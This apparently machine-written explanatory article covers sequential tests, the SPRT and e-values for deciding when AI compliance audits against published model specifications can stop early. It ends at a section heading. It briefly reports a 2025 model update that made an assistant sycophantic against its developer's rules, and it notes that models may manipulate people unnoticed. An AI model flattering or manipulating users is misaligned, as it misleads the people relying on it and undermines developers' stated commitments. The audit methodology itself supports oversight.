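# Sequential and anytime-valid testing for early stopping in model compliance audits

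## What does a compliance audit test, and why does stopping early cause errors?

A compliance audit of an AI model measures how often the model breaks the rules its developer has published for it. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution are examples of such rules. An auditor sends the model prompts that bear on a rule, labels each response as following or breaking the rule, and uses the labels to decide whether the model complies.

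Labels take time and money, and a specification contains dozens or hundreds of rules, so an auditor has good reason to stop testing a rule as soon as the result looks settled. But the error rates of ordinary statistical tests hold only if the number of observations does not depend on the observed results. Sequential tests, which statisticians have developed since the 1940s, keep their error rates when the auditor uses the data to decide when to stop.

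### Why outsiders want audits

A published specification describes intended behaviour. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) makes clear that the company does not claim its models already behave this way. Training can lag behind the text or teach a model something that contradicts it. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made it more sycophantic, meaning more likely to flatter and agree, although the Model Spec forbade this. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman et al., 2025) cites the episode as a reason for third-party audits.

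In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI, Chan argues that a specification helps the public only if the public also has evidence that models follow it. A parent might read a specification to decide whether a child should use a model. Without evidence of adherence, the parent may trust a model that ignores its rules, and a developer under public pressure may change the specification without changing the model. Chan finds the existing evidence patchy. Some violations are hard to notice (people may never realise that a model has manipulated them), evaluations can miss behaviour that appears only in very long conversations, and some rules have no clearly corresponding evaluation. When an incident comes to light, outsiders may be unable to tell whether it was isolated or part of a pattern.

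A measured violation rate for each rule would help with that last problem, but Chan also warns that adherence percentages can be hard to interpret. A score of 95%, or a gap between 95% and 98%, may mean little. One reason is that someone has to make a value judgment about how much adherence is enough. Another is that the possible scores depend on the number of prompts. With 20 prompts, a single violation lowers the score from 100% to 95%, so a score of 98% is impossible.

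### Rules, queries and two kinds of error

An auditor first splits the specification into rules, each a single testable statement. For example, one clause of the Model Spec requires the model to follow all applicable instructions unless they conflict with an instruction of higher authority. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) gives an example test of this clause, in which a developer's message tells the model to answer only with a single haiku and a user then asks for three haikus to choose from. Only a response with one haiku follows the rule.

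A query is one such prompt together with the label on the response. A judge, either a person or another model, assigns the label and may be wrong. The labels are evidence about the violation rate, which nobody observes directly. This is the probability that a response breaks the rule when prompts come from a stated distribution. The distribution is part of the definition, so the same model can have a violation rate near zero in everyday conversation and a high one under hostile prompting.

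The auditor compares the violation rate with a tolerance, the rate above which the rule counts as violated, and declares the rule met, violated or undecided. This verdict can be wrong in two ways. Suppose the tolerance is 10%. In a false pass, the auditor declares the rule met although the model breaks it more than 10% of the time. In a false fail, the auditor declares the rule violated although the model stays within the tolerance.

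To control these errors, a statistician assumes the opposite of the verdict, called the null hypothesis, and checks whether the data are strong evidence against it. For an auditor who wants to pass the rule, the null hypothesis is that the violation rate is above 10%. For one who wants to fail it, the null hypothesis is that the rate is 10% or lower. The error level, here 5%, is the highest probability the auditor will accept of wrongly rejecting the null hypothesis. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis were true, of seeing data that count against it at least as strongly as the data in hand. The auditor rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value is 5% or less.

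Suppose the auditor sends 20 queries and all 20 responses keep the rule. If the true violation rate were 10%, 20 independent responses would all keep the rule with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. (The calculation uses the borderline rate because higher violation rates make a clean run even less likely.) The p-value is therefore about 12%, and the auditor cannot pass the rule. This figure is how often a model right at the tolerance would produce a record this clean, not the probability that the model violates the rule. The shortest clean run that brings the p-value below 5% is 29 responses, because 0.9²⁹ is about 0.047.

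Twenty queries can, however, be enough to fail a model on a rule. A model that breaks the rule at the tolerated 10% rate produces five or more violations in 20 responses with a probability of only 4.3%, so five violations are enough for a "violated" result. An audit with 20 queries per rule can therefore end in "violated" or "undecided", but never in "met". It also has low sensitivity, since a model that breaks the rule 20% of the time, twice the tolerated rate, reaches five violations in only 37% of such audits.

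Stricter tolerances require far more data. The number of consecutive clean responses needed at the 5% level is roughly three divided by the tolerance, so a tolerance of 1% requires 299 and a tolerance of 0.1% requires nearly 3,000. A 10% tolerance would be far too lax for a rule such as OpenAI's absolute ban on sexual content involving minors, and a few dozen clean responses would provide almost no evidence that the model complies with it.

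### How much evidence real audits collect per rule

Ahmed and colleagues describe *SpecEval* as the first systematic audit of models against their developers' own specifications. It covers 46 statements from OpenAI's Model Spec, 49 from Anthropic's 2023 constitution and 23 from Google's rules for Sparrow, an earlier dialogue agent. For each statement, a language model proposed scenarios and wrote prompts over three rounds, while a judge model graded trial responses from 1 to 5. The researchers kept 20 prompts per statement, spread evenly over those grades to draw out both good and bad behaviour. That made 920 prompts for OpenAI's specification and 2,360 in all. Sixteen models from six developers answered them, and judge models marked each answer as adherent or not.

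For the headline scores, each developer's model judged that developer's responses against the developer's own specification. Anthropic scored 0.816, OpenAI 0.759 and Google 0.64. Google's score warrants some caution because, as Chan notes, it is unclear whether the Sparrow rules still apply to Google's models.

If the 920 prompts are treated as independent draws, OpenAI's average score of 0.759 has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points either way. For a single statement with the same underlying rate, tested on 20 prompts, the margin is nearly 20 points either way. The audit therefore supports a comparison of developers much better than a verdict on any one rule. By the calculation above, none of the 46 OpenAI statements could have passed at a 10% tolerance, even with a perfect record. Ahmed and colleagues did not aim to give such verdicts, and because they selected prompts by grade,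 their scores do not estimate how often the models break the rules in ordinary use.

OpenAI's own suite covers more clauses with fewer prompts for each. Guo and Wolfe report 596 prompts for 225 focus areas, each an important clause of the Model Spec, which averages under three prompts per clause. Each prompt comes with a short rubric, and a grader model (GPT-5 Thinking) scores the response from 1 to 7, with 6 and 7 counting as compliant. Overall compliance rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 80% for o3, 82% for GPT-5 Instant and 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. Two later models scored slightly below that, GPT-5.3 Instant at 84% and GPT-5.4 Thinking at 87%.

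In *Model Spec Evals*, OpenAI sampled each model 20 times on every prompt, giving about 53 responses per focus area, but these come from only two or three situations. Repeating a prompt shows how consistently the model handles it and adds little about the other situations the clause covers. If one counts prompts instead of responses, three clean results give a p-value of 0.9³, or about 0.73, against the hypothesis of a 10% violation rate. Guo and Wolfe call the suite a "low-resolution view" of adherence and advise readers not to take the absolute scores too seriously, because the scores don't reflect how important each prompt is or how common it is in real use.

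The March 2026 suite appears to be the latest edition, but the Model Spec has changed since then. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised it around five values, as reported in CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* (2026), and said that current models do not yet fully reflect the new text. The revision also dropped most of the detailed guidance on style, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), so some of the suite's style prompts probably test clauses that no longer exist.

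Both audits fixed the number of prompts in advance, which keeps ordinary tests valid as far as stopping is concerned but divides the queries poorly among rules. An auditor who sees five violations in the first eight responses already has a p-value of about 0.04% against the hypothesis that the model meets the rule, and twelve more queries will hardly change the verdict. Those queries would be more useful for testing a rule with one violation in 20 responses. In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of AI benchmarks in general, which run to their planned size even when the outcome is already clear.

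The waste is small when a model labels the responses. Ahmed and colleagues spent about 60 dollars on all their generated text. The waste is much larger when people do the labelling, and it grows with every rule that requires hundreds of queries.

### What repeated looks do to the error level

Checking the p-value as labels come in and stopping once it drops below 5% can reduce the number of labels needed, but with an ordinary test it produces far more false verdicts than the error level allows. Statisticians use the term optional stopping for letting the data collected so far determine when collection ends.

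Suppose an auditor hopes to pass a rule at the 10% tolerance and sends 29 queries. If there are no violations, the rule passes. Otherwise, the auditor continues to 46 queries, where at most one violation gives a p-value under 5%. If the rule still doesn't pass, the auditor continues to 61 queries and then to 76, where an ordinary test allows at most two and three violations, respectively. Suppose also that the true violation rate is 10% or slightly higher, so that any pass is a false pass.

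| Queries so far | Most violations allowed for a pass | Chance of a false pass from this test alone | Chance of a false pass at this look or earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 46 | 1 | 4.8% | 7.2% |
| 61 | 2 | 4.9% | 9.0% |
| 76 | 3 | 4.7% | 10.3% |

Each test in the table has an error rate of at most 5% on its own, but after four looks the error rate of the whole procedure is twice that. The extra 2.5 percentage points at the second look come from models that had one violation in the first 29 responses and then, by chance, none in the next 17. An auditor who had committed to 29 queries would have left those rules undecided.

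Stopping early causes errors because the auditor collects more data after a nonsignificant look but treats a significant one as final. A lucky streak therefore ends the audit with a false pass before later responses can correct it. An auditor searching for violations will likewise produce false fails by stopping at the first unlucky streak.

Medical statisticians calculated decades ago how much repeated looks raise the chance of a false finding, because doctors running clinical trials also look at results as they arrive. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, tabulated this chance for a comparison of two equally good treatments, tested at the 5% level at equal intervals. The chance of at least one false finding is 14% with five looks, 19% with ten and 25% with twenty. These figures assume normally distributed measurements, but Pocock reports broadly similar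 results for other kinds of data. McPherson had already reported in 1974 that ten unadjusted looks raise a 5% error level to almost 20%, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson’s 1974 article on sequential analysis*.

The standard reference for yes-or-no data, which an audit produces, is a 1969 table by Armitage, McPherson and Rowe. Statistics in Seattle's *Weekend at Bernoulli's* (2014) reproduces it by simulation, for a true rate of one half and a two-sided 5% test after every observation. The false-positive rate reaches about 10% by 20 observations, 17% by 50, 23% by 100 and 26% by 150. Twenty looks raise the rate less here than in Pocock's table, mainly because even a unanimous result is not significant at this level with five observations or fewer, so the first five looks cannot produce a false positive.

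Ten independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false rejection 40% of the time. Ten looks at one growing sample do so less often because they share data. For example, nine tenths of the data in the tenth look was already in the ninth. The chance of a false rejection still keeps growing with each additional look, but more slowly than it would with independent tests.

Suppose an auditor tests after 100 queries, then after 10,000, then after a million. Each time, the earlier queries make up only 1% of the new sample, so the new p-value hardly depends on the old one. Each test therefore adds a nearly independent 5% chance of a false rejection. The chance of no false rejection in k such tests is about 0.95 to the power k, which shrinks towards zero as k grows. With no limit on the number of queries, the auditor will eventually reject a true null hypothesis with probability 1.

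Nobody audits on that scale, and the error rate rises slowly toward 100%. Pocock gives 53% after 1,000 looks. For an audit with a few dozen or a few hundred queries per rule, the realistic danger is an actual error rate of 10% to 25% when the stated rate is 5%.

The habit has persisted despite long-standing disapproval. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, trace warnings back to 1940, when the mathematician William Feller saw the practice in studies of extra-sensory perception. In 1954 the statistician Francis Anscombe called it "sampling to a foregone conclusion". In a more recent survey of over 2,000 psychologists, 56% admitted to deciding whether to collect more data after checking whether their results were significant. Probably few of them meant to cheat. Ramdas and colleagues quote the lead author of a well-known and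 later disavowed study of "power posing", who said of checking the effect after each small group of subjects that "It seemed like saving money". An auditor with a limited budget has the same reason to check results early.

### Two replies

Some Bayesian statisticians reject the premise. A Bayesian auditor starts with a prior, a probability distribution over possible violation rates, and updates it with each label to get a posterior. The posterior depends only on the prior and the labels, so it is the same whether or not the auditor was peeking. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) builds a stopping method for language model evaluations on this principle, with the caveat that stopping decisions may be invalid if the evaluator picks items adaptively or the model changes during the evaluation. Ramdas and colleagues accept the principle when the prior represents what someone believed before seeing any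 data, but warn that default priors used for convenience can cause problems.

In the running example, suppose a Bayesian auditor starts with every violation rate equally likely and passes the rule once the posterior gives a 95% probability to rates below 10%. This auditor stops after 28 responses with no violations, 45 with one, 60 with two, or 75 with three. Each of these stopping points is one query earlier than in the table. A model whose violation rate is exactly at the 10% tolerance passes within 75 queries about 11% of the time. The Bayesian's 95% is still correct, because it is an average over all the rates the prior allows. But a developer and its critics are unlikely to agree on a prior, and an auditor who promises both sides that a violated rule will pass at most 5% of the time, whatever the true rate, breaks that promise by using this procedure.

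The other approach keeps the ordinary test but requires a smaller p-value at each look. Pocock calculated the threshold for each look that keeps the overall error rate at 5%: 1.58% for five looks, 1.06% for ten and 0.75% for twenty. He applied this to a lymphoma trial with five planned looks. The p-value at the last look was below 5% but above 1.58%, and Pocock called the apparent advantage of one drug combination interesting but inconclusive.

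The correction works, but Pocock notes that the investigators must decide in advance how many looks they will take. A trial with a meeting every six months can do that. It is much harder for an auditor with 46 rules and one budget, who wants to drop a rule as soon as its result is clear, move its remaining queries to another rule, and perhaps run more queries if the budget grows. Such an auditor needs a test whose error probability stays below 5% at any stopping time, including one chosen after seeing the labels. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) calls such a test anytime valid, which is the current term.

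## How does the sequential probability ratio test decide one rule?

The sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) lets an auditor check the evidence after every query while limiting the chance of a false verdict. The auditor chooses an acceptable violation rate and an unacceptable one, keeps a running score of how much better one rate fits the labels than the other, and stops when the score crosses a boundary. With rates of 5% and 15%, the auditor can declare a rule met after 27 clean responses in a row, or violated after three violations in a row.

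### Origin in weapons testing

Abraham Wald devised the test in 1943 as a member of the Statistical Research Group, which worked on military problems at Columbia University. *A Review of Sequential Analysis* (Wojton, Medlin and colleagues, 2020) traces the test to a Navy captain, Garret Schuyler, who wanted a rule, set in advance, for ending anti-aircraft trials early. These trials could take thousands of rounds, but an experienced observer could sometimes tell after a few hundred that a new weapon was much better or worse than hoped.

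W. Allen Wallis, who directed the group, and the economist Milton Friedman made some progress on the problem and then took it to Wald. Conversable Economist's *Lessons from World War II statisticians* (2020) quotes Wallis's account of Wald's response. Wald first suspected that sequential tests might exist but would be less powerful than existing tests. A day later he phoned to say that they were more powerful and that he knew how to construct them.

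In 1929 Harold Dodge and Harry Romig proposed a simpler version of the idea for factory inspection, in which inspectors take a small sample from each batch of goods and a larger one only if the first is inconclusive. Wald's test applies the same reasoning after every item. The US authorities kept the test secret for a time, and Wald published it in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945).

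### The running score

The SPRT compares two exact violation rates. In the running example these are 5% and 15%, on either side of the 10% tolerance. A violation has probability 0.15 at the higher rate and 0.05 at the lower one, so it is three times as likely at the higher rate. A clean response has probability 0.85 at the higher rate and 0.95 at the lower one, a ratio of about 0.895. If the responses are independent, the ratios multiply. After n queries with s violations, the likelihood ratio is

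Λ = 3ˢ × (0.85/0.95)ⁿ⁻ˢ.

A value of 10 means that the labels so far are ten times as likely at a violation rate of 15% as at 5%.

The auditor declares the rule violated once Λ reaches an upper boundary A, declares it met once Λ falls to a lower boundary B, and otherwise sends another query. Wald set the boundaries at

A = (1 − β)/α and B = β/(1 − α),

where α is the error level for false fails and β the error level for false passes. With both at 5%, A is 19 and B is 1/19.

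Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. The score starts at zero, each violation adds 1.099, each clean response subtracts 0.111, and the test ends at +2.944 or −2.944. A violation therefore moves the score about ten times as far as a clean response does. The auditor can work out the stopping points before the audit begins:

| Violations so far | "Violated" if the count gets this high by query | "Met" if the count is still this low at query |
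|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 27 |
| 1 | – | 38 |
| 2 | – | 49 |
| 3 | 6 | 60 |
| 4 | 17 | 70 |
| 5 | 27 | 81 |
| 6 | 38 | 92 |

If five of a rule's first eight responses are violations, the third violation must have come by the sixth query, so the test would have reached a verdict by then.

### Why the boundaries limit the errors

Every sequence of labels that leads to a "violated" verdict has a likelihood ratio of at least A, so it is at least A times as probable at a violation rate of 15% as at 5%. Adding up the probabilities of all these sequences shows that the chance of a "violated" verdict is also at least A times as high at 15% as at 5%.

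Let α′ be the test's actual chance of a false fail at 5%, and β′ its actual chance of a false pass at 15%. The test eventually stops with probability 1, so the chance of a "violated" verdict at 15% is 1 − β′. The argument above then gives α′ ≤ (1 − β′)/A. The same argument for sequences that end in "met" gives β′ ≤ B(1 − α′). Wald obtained his boundaries by treating both inequalities as equalities and solving for A and B.

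The proof does not depend on how many times the auditor checks the score, so the auditor can check after every query without the correction that Pocock's method requires. The proof also holds if people label responses in batches and the auditor checks only at the end of each batch, but the auditor then uses some queries that checking after every label would have saved.

Wald's boundaries do not quite guarantee the stated error levels, because the score usually jumps past a boundary instead of landing on it, which is called overshoot. *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* (Fischer and Ramdas, 2024) gives the limits that the boundaries do guarantee. The false-fail probability is at most α/(1 − β), the false-pass probability is at most β/(1 − α), and their sum is at most α + β. In the running example, each error probability could in principle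 reach 5.3%, but their sum cannot exceed 10%.

The test's exact false-fail probability is 3.5% when the true violation rate is 5%, and its exact false-pass probability is 4.8% when the true rate is 15%. The false-fail probability is further below 5% because violations move the score in large steps, so the score overshoots the upper boundary by more than the lower one.

An auditor who needs a strict guarantee for each error can instead use the boundaries 1/α and β, which here are 20 and 1/20. They follow from the same inequalities, and the upper one is also an instance of a more general guarantee for e-values. The change makes almost no difference in this example. A "met" verdict still takes 27 clean responses in a row, and three violations must now fall within the first five queries instead of the first six.

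The test can also recover the evidence wasted when the ratio overshoots the boundary. Fischer and Ramdas cap the ratio at the boundary, then use the slack to multiply the evidence from each observation by a factor of at least one. In their simulations with normally distributed data and no boundary for accepting the null hypothesis, this saved between 3.4% and 11.8% of the observations on average. They expect smaller gains when a single observation can push the ratio only slightly past the boundary.

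### How many queries the test needs

Wald also found a simple way to estimate the average length of the test. The average final score equals the average change per query multiplied by the average number of queries.

At a true violation rate of 5%, the score changes by an average of 0.05 × 1.099 − 0.95 × 0.111, or −0.0507, per query. If we ignore overshoot, the final score is −2.944 with probability 0.95 and +2.944 with probability 0.05, for an average of −2.65. Dividing −2.65 by −0.0507 gives the average number of queries before the test stops, about 52. At a true rate of 15%, the average change is +0.0703 and the same calculation gives about 38 queries.

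At a rate of about 9.2%, the effects of violations and clean responses on the score cancel out on average, so the division no longer works. The auditor can use squared scores instead. The square of the final score is 2.944², or 8.67, and each query adds 0.122 to the expected square of the score. Dividing 8.67 by 0.122 gives an average of about 71 queries.

These figures are slightly too low because the score overshoots the boundary. Exact calculation gives about 55 queries at a 5% violation rate, 43 at 15% and roughly 80 near 9%. Novikov, Novikov and Farkhshatov (2021), in *A computational approach to the Kiefer-Weiss problem*, calculate that a test with a fixed number of queries needs 93 to keep both errors at 5% for this pair of violation rates. That test fails the rule if it finds nine or more violations. The usual normal approximation gives 90 queries instead of 93.

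### Rates other than 5% and 15%

The error levels also apply to all violation rates below 5% and above 15%, which matters because no real model has a rate of exactly 5% or 15%. We can model an audit by drawing a random number between 0 and 1 for each query and counting a violation whenever the number is below the model's violation rate. If we keep the same numbers and raise the rate, some clean responses may become violations, but no violations become clean. The score after each query is therefore at least as high as it was at the lower rate, and any audit that ended in "violated" still does.

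The chance of a "violated" verdict thus rises with the violation rate. If a test fails a model with a 5% violation rate at most 5% of the time, it will fail a model with a lower rate no more often. Likewise, if it passes a model with a 15% rate at most 5% of the time, it will pass one with a higher rate no more often. Fischer and Ramdas give the general condition that larger observations must always be stronger evidence for the higher rate.

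When the true rate is between 5% and 15%, the test guarantees nothing about the verdict. Statisticians call this range the indifference zone, because choosing those two rates implies that either verdict is tolerable between them. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) justifies this on the usual grounds that the correct decision often matters little, and may not even be feasible, when the hypotheses are very close.

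That justification is doubtful for a compliance audit with a stated tolerance of 10%. By exact calculation, a model that breaks the rule 10% of the time gets a "met" verdict in about 40% of audits, and a model just above the tolerance gets one almost as often. The test limits false passes to 5% only when the violation rate is 15% or higher. An auditor who uses this test should report a "met" verdict as evidence that the violation rate is below 15%, not below 10%.

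To extend the protection down to the tolerance, the auditor has to set the unacceptable rate at 10% and choose a lower acceptable rate. The table shows two such choices, with error levels of 5% and average test lengths calculated from Wald's formula.

| Acceptable and unacceptable rates | Clean responses in a row for "met" | Average queries at the acceptable rate | Average queries at the unacceptable rate |
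|---|---|---|---|
| 5% and 15% | 27 | 52 | 38 |
| 2% and 10% | 35 | 52 | 31 |
| 5% and 10% | 55 | 159 | 128 |

Testing 2% against 10% takes about as many queries as the original test, but the auditor fails a model with a 5% violation rate almost half the time, although 5% is well within the tolerance. Testing 5% against 10% makes this unfair result less common but takes roughly three times as many queries. No choice of rates removes the zone between them, because the number of queries grows without limit as the two rates approach each other. An auditor should therefore publish both rates with the verdict, because the tolerance alone does not determine them.

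### What the optimality theorem covers

Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that an SPRT for two given rates needs no more queries on average than any other test whose error probabilities at those rates are both no larger. This holds whether the true rate is the lower or the higher of the two, and the other test can be sequential or use a fixed number of queries.

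The SPRT is unusual in minimising the average number of queries at both rates. The proof gives each rate a prior probability and assigns a loss to each query and each false verdict. Because the responses are independent, the current probability of each rate summarises everything the auditor needs to know about the past, and it depends on the labels only through the likelihood ratio. The policy with the lowest expected loss therefore continues while the ratio lies between two boundaries, as the SPRT does. For any prior, some choice of losses makes a given SPRT the policy with the lowest expected loss. If another test had no larger error probabilities and a lower average number of queries at either rate, a prior that put nearly all its weight on that rate would give the other test a lower expected loss, which is a contradiction.

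The theorem assumes that responses are independent and that the probability of a violation is constant. It also compares the SPRT only with tests that match its actual error probabilities, which are 3.5% and 4.8% in the running example. The test with boundaries at ±2.944 therefore doesn't use the fewest queries on average among tests that keep both errors at 5%. Novikov and colleagues calculate that boundaries of −2.90 and +2.59 bring both errors almost exactly to 5%. With these boundaries, three violations within the first nine queries are enough to fail a rule.

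More importantly, the theorem covers only the averages at the two chosen rates. It gives no assurance about a model whose rate lies between them, or about how long an unlucky audit may last. Novikov and colleagues compared three tests with 5% errors at a true violation rate of 8.2%, close to the rate at which the SPRT takes longest:

| Test | Average queries | 99% of audits finish within | Maximum |
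|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed size | 93 | 93 | 93 |
| SPRT | 72 | 269 | No limit |
| Lowest worst-case average | 65 | 134 | 182 |

The SPRT still needs fewer queries on average than the fixed-size test here, but one audit in a hundred takes nearly three times as many queries as the fixed-size test. With stricter error levels, the SPRT needs more queries even on average. At 0.1% for both errors, it needs an average of 388 queries at its difficult rate, while the fixed-size test needs 322.

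The last row of the table is a solution to the Kiefer–Weiss problem, which Jack Kiefer and Lionel Weiss studied in 1957. The problem is to find the test with the smallest average length at the rate where that average is largest. The test's boundaries start further apart than those of the SPRT and then close in, as *Fading Boundaries* (2020) describes. Stopping therefore takes strong evidence at first and weaker evidence later, so that the test comes to an end. Finding the exact boundaries takes a computer search.

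In 1976 Gary Lorden proposed a simple approximation, the 2-SPRT. The auditor picks a third rate between the other two, say 9%, and tracks two likelihood ratios, 9% over 5% and 9% over 15%. As soon as either ratio reaches 20, the auditor rejects the rate in its denominator. Rejecting 15% means "met", and rejecting 5% means "violated". Each error probability is at most 1/20.

On a graph of violations against queries, the region in which the auditor continues is a triangle, so the test has to end. In the running example, it ends within 189 queries. However, it takes longer to reach a verdict on easy rules. It takes 44 responses instead of 27 for a model that never breaks the rule, and six instead of three for a model that always does. Bartroff and Tartakovsky report that in Lorden's own experiments with normally distributed data, the 2-SPRT was over 99% as efficient as the optimal test at the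 intermediate rate.

Whether an auditor should accept that drawback depends on how many rules are likely to be borderline. Novikov and colleagues point out that at the difficult rate the optimal test's verdict is about as informative as a coin flip, and they consider performance at the two chosen rates more important in practice. If most rules are clearly met or clearly broken, the SPRT will use fewer queries overall. The few borderline rules can still take up a large share of those queries and yield verdicts that carry little information, which is a good reason to limit queries and accept an undecided result.

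### What a query cap does to the errors

If the auditor stops at 60 queries per rule, whatever the score, the effect on the error probabilities depends on what the auditor then declares.

False verdicts become less common if the auditor records every unfinished rule as undecided, because a verdict still requires crossing a boundary, and every crossing within 60 queries would also have happened without the cap. By exact calculation, the false-fail probability at a true rate of 5% falls from 3.5% to 2.7%, and the false-pass probability at 15% falls from 4.8% to 3.4%. The same reasoning applies if the auditor abandons a rule for any other reason, such as a budget cut or a more urgent rule, and records it as undecided. But this leaves many rules undecided. At a true rate of 5%, 27% of audits reach the cap without a verdict, compared with 48% at 10% and 22% at 15%.

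An auditor who wants a verdict on every rule might instead decide unfinished rules by the sign of the score at the cap. After 60 queries, an unfinished rule would pass with four or five violations and fail with six or seven. The false-fail probability then rises to 8.1% and the false-pass probability to 10.2%, about twice the stated 5%. To force a verdict and keep both probabilities at 5%, the auditor would have to recalculate the boundaries with the cap included, or use a test such as the 2-SPRT, which is designed to end within a limited number of queries.

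A cap also lets auditors know in advance the most queries an audit can take. A US military handbook on reliability testing, quoted by Wojton and colleagues, recommends planning a sequential test around its maximum length rather than its expected length, to avoid overruns. For the 46 OpenAI statements in SpecEval, a cap of 60 queries per statement means a maximum of 2,760. The audit would use about 2,060 queries on average if the model broke each rule at a rate of 5%, and 1,242 if it never broke any.

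## How do e-values keep a verdict valid whenever the auditor stops?

An e-value is a number that measures the evidence against a hypothesis and averages at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. An auditor can update it after every response and stop at any point, for any reason. If the auditor gives a verdict only when the e-value has reached 20, the chance of a false verdict is at most 5%. In the running example, 36 clean responses in a row are enough to declare a rule met.

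### Audits that end for outside reasons

The SPRT requires the auditor to continue until the score crosses a boundary, but a real audit can end sooner if the money runs out or the developer withdraws access. Reporting "undecided" is then safe, but it makes no use of the labels already collected.

Suppose an auditor testing a violation rate of 2% against one of 10% loses access after 30 clean responses, five short of a "met" verdict. The labels are 12.9 times as likely at 2% as at 10%. But Wald's error levels apply only when the test stops at one of his boundaries, so they don't cover a ratio reached when somebody else ended the test. They also don't cover a colleague who later regains access and continues with a different pair of rates.

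P-values have a similar problem, and they depend even on plans that were never carried out. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) describes a data scientist who plans to collect 10,000 observations, does so, and gets a p-value of 4%. But he looked at the data once, halfway through, and would have stopped there if the result had been extreme. The p-value is wrong because he could have stopped at 5,000 observations, even though he collected all 10,000. To calculate a correct p-value, an auditor who might lose access at any time would need to know when and why that could have happened.

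### From e-values to e-processes

To pass a rule, the auditor tests the hypothesis that the model breaks it more than 10% of the time. Suppose the auditor expects the true rate to be about 2%. The evidence starts at 1. A clean response multiplies it by 0.98/0.90, or 1.089, which is how much likelier a clean response is at 2% than at 10%. A violation multiplies it by 0.02/0.10, or 0.2. After n responses with s violations, the evidence is

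E = 0.2ˢ × (0.98/0.90)ⁿ⁻ˢ.

This is the likelihood ratio from the SPRT for 2% against 10%, turned upside down. It has a property that holds for every violation rate above the tolerance. If the true rate is p, the next response multiplies the evidence on average by

(1 − p) × 1.089 + p × 0.2 = 1.089 − 0.889p.

This average is 1 at a violation rate of 10% and less than 1 at any higher rate, so when the model violates the rule, the evidence can rise by luck but doesn't grow on average.

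An e-value is a non-negative number, calculated from the data, whose expected value is at most 1 if the tested hypothesis is true. The evidence after 30 queries is an e-value. A test supermartingale is a sequence of non-negative numbers that starts at 1 and whose expected next value, given everything seen so far, is never higher than its current value. An e-process is a running measure of evidence that is an e-value whenever the auditor stops, as long as the decision to stop doesn't use future responses.

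Every test supermartingale is an e-process, by a theorem usually attributed to Joseph Doob, but not every e-process is a test supermartingale. An e-process only has to stay at or below some test supermartingale for each probability distribution the hypothesis allows, and that supermartingale can differ between distributions. The looser definition matters for very broad hypotheses, such as that the order of the data carries no information. Ramdas and colleagues point out that no useful test supermartingale exists for that hypothesis when the test uses all the data, although useful e-processes do. For a single rule with yes-or-no labels, a test supermartingale is enough.

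### Why a threshold of 20 is enough

The guarantee comes from an inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939. Suppose 1,000 auditors each test a separate copy of a model that breaks the rule more than 10% of the time, and each auditor stops and passes the model once the evidence reaches 20.

Each auditor starts with evidence of 1, so the total is 1,000. Auditors who have stopped keep the evidence they have. For the others, each new response multiplies the evidence by at most 1 on average, so the expected total never rises above 1,000. Every auditor who has passed the model has evidence of at least 20, and nobody's evidence is negative, so the expected number of auditors who have passed it is at most 50, or 5%. This limit holds after any number of queries, so it also applies to auditors who never give up.

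An auditor who rejects a hypothesis only when the evidence against it reaches 1/α will wrongly reject it with probability at most α, whatever the reason for stopping. If α is 0.05, the threshold is 20. An auditor who runs out of money at 12.9 gives no verdict, and one who arbitrarily stops at 25 can reject because the evidence has already reached 20.

The proof would fail if the evidence could become negative. A gambler with unlimited credit can double the stake after every loss and is sure to come out ahead eventually, even at fair odds, but one who can't go into debt may run out of money first.

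In the running example, the limit is nearly exact. A clean response raises the evidence by about 9%, so the evidence at a "met" verdict is between 20 and 21.8. A model exactly at the tolerance then passes with a probability between 4.6% and 5% if the auditor never gives up, by the same argument that limits the SPRT's errors.

Ramdas and Wang also show that any sequential test that keeps its chance of ever wrongly rejecting the hypothesis below 5% can be expressed as an e-process. This e-process is 0 until the test rejects and 20 from then on, so comparing it with 20 reproduces the original test. Not all e-processes are equally useful, though, since an auditor learns nothing from one that stays at 0 until the end.

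### Evidence as winnings

Glenn Shafer proposed in 2021 that statisticians explain tests as bets, and Ramdas and colleagues, who include Shafer, build their whole account on the idea. In the running example, an auditor who doubts that the model violates the rule starts with one dollar. Before each response, the auditor can buy tickets for a dollar each. A ticket pays $1.089 if the response is clean and 20 cents if it is a violation. The price is fair if the violation rate is 10% and too high if the rate is above that. The auditor spends all the money on tickets every time, so the money in hand always equals the evidence.

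Turning $1 into $20 at fair or unfavourable odds is unlikely, so an auditor who manages it has good reason to think the odds were wrong. The auditor can stop at any time because a gambler in a fair game gains no advantage by choosing when to leave.

The auditor who lost access after 30 clean responses can report evidence of 12.9. If the model did violate the rule, the evidence would ever reach 12.9 in at most 1/12.9, or 7.8%, of audits. This does not mean that compliance is 12.9 times as likely as violation, which would also depend on how plausible each was before the audit.

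E-values also allow an auditor to grade findings. Suppose an auditor calls a rule "violated" at the 5% level or "clearly violated" at the 1% level, depending on the data. Ramdas and Wang analyse such schemes by giving each false finding a penalty of one divided by its level, here 20 and 100. With ordinary p-values, a model exactly at the tolerance could incur the smaller penalty 4% of the time and the larger one 1% of the time, for an average of 1.8. Using either level alone would have kept the average to 1. If the auditor instead requires e-values of at least 20 and 100, the penalty never exceeds the e-value, so the average penalty stays at or below 1.

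### Testing one rule in both directions

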